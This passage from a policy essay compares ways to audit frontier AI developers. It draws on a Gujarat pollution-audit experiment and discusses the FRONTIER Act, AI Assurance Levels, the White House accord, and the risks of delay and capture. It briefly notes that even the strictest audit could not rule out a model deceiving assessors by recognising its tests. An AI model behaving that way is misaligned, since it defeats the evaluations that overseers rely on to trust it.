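- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced return visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20 percent.
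- In the second year, auditors earned more if the return visits confirmed their readings.

The new system cut the share of audits that falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit from 29 percent to about 6 percent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most.

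Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Return visits can deter cheating even when they are fairly rare. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of escaping detection.

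The FRONTIER Act looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. It relies on licences, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence, while the developer still picks and pays the assessor. The government could also order a further assessment to try to reproduce an earlier finding. That could work like Gujarat's return visits if officials chose some cases at random instead of waiting until they were suspicious.

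Some of the experiment would not carry over to AI. Pollution is a quantity, so a second engineer can measure it again. A second AI assessor could rerun a test on the same checkpoint or reread the same transcripts, which would expose a colleague who had invented or softened a result, but not a mistake that both assessors made about what the result meant.

Random assignment also needs several assessors who can do the same job. OpenAI's four assessors have different skills, so a lottery among them would make little sense, although one could work within each speciality as the field grows. Gujarat's plants had to take part because the regulator could close any plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas an AI developer can leave a voluntary scheme.

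Central payment would be easier to copy. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They would also rotate assessors after a set period, but Gujarat's old system was corrupt despite rotation. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a harsh report, so a compulsory levy would protect assessors better.

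### What an audit can rule out

Even an assessor with secure funding can vouch only for what it has examined. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

At AAL-1, the best current practice, assessors depend heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess one system. They can find errors in that evidence but can't rule out that the company left something out. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and assess the whole company. They could check, for example, whether a developer that publishes careful tests of its public model also tests the models it uses internally. A company might still be able to mislead them deliberately. They take even less on trust at AAL-3, but they can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

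Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

Even an AAL-4 audit, which would rule out deception by the company, could not rule out deception by a model that recognised its tests.

### Approval, supervised auditors or promises

These reforms could form part of three broad designs, which differ mainly in who can say no:

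| Design | Who decides on release | Who chooses the outside checker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A regulator | The regulator does the checking | *Certified Safe* (a proposal) |
| Private auditors under public supervision | The developer, unless the government intervenes | The developer, from a licensed list | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
| Voluntary agreement | The developer | The developer | White House accord (signed in September 2026) |

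Under the approval system in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission to begin any training run above a high threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document stating the conditions of use.

The main advantage of approval is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. However, nobody can yet design experiments that would settle whether a model is aligned, so a regulator would have to refuse every model or accept weak evidence. The proposal also acknowledges that a company could use a model internally without permission, and that computing power may not reliably indicate which models are dangerous. In a more modest version, which could work sooner, the regulator would withhold permission until the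 developer had registered its tests, opened its records and answered its assessors' objections, but would not claim to certify that the model was aligned.

Supervised private auditing would require less work from the government. Fathom argues that competing assessors would improve their methods faster than a law could. Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. But unless assessors are randomly assigned or centrally paid, they might compete by being lenient.

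Two California bills in 2025 covered parts of this design. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the White House accord. In it, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set a common test method or create a government-appointed auditor.

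The accord has auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A monitor can operate as intended and still miss the behaviour that matters, much as Boeing followed the established certification process and still produced a dangerous aircraft. Under the FRONTIER Act, an audit would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, and the largest developers would also need a separate assessment of whether the framework was good enough.

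SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 fall between voluntary promises and supervised auditing. Trahan's office groups them as closely related laws in a field that covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The EU code also falls between the two. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it gives them a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and Koivula and Tlaie note that it sometimes requires independent assessment.

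As first written, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties of these kinds on AI developers. That is a bad trade if the federal rules turn out weaker. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

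Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed putting more of the burden on developers. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products. Other proposals include banning superintelligent AI and requiring a way to shut systems down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers in January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

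### Cost, delay and capture

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold has spent $10 billion on AI in three years. Paying $10 million a year for assessment would add 0.3 percent to that spending. Smaller developers would feel the cost more, which is a good reason to keep the heaviest duties for the largest.

Delay is a more serious objection, particularly to approval. The FRONTIER Act avoids it by letting assessment continue alongside development, with a report at least every six months, so people could use a new model for months before any report covered it. Several assessors consider 20 working days the usual minimum for an independent evaluation, and waiting for one that long would delay a release by about four weeks. That is a long time in AI, but much shorter than the five years the FAA says it spent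 certifying the MAX.

A deadline can limit delay, though it may also protect the product rather than the public. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States.

Both government approval and supervised auditing need experts who are hard to find. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not have to hire a licensed assessor until at least a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The EU code similarly excuses a developer that has searched for a qualified assessor and found none. The American government would also need experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill has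 a new official license assessors, but creates that official's post in one line of its definitions.

The bill would protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct, because cautious firms might otherwise decline to become assessors. But this protection would also remove one reason to be careful, leaving the threat of losing a licence as the main one.

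Government officials, like private auditors, can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the companies they check. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The FRONTIER Act would require a government watchdog to report each year on whether assessors were truly independent of the AI industry, but not on whether the officials who license them were.

Publishing the rules would make industry capture easier to see. In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to discuss how the government would oversee advanced models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The following month a group of organisations was still asking the administration to release its framework for reviewing those models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).
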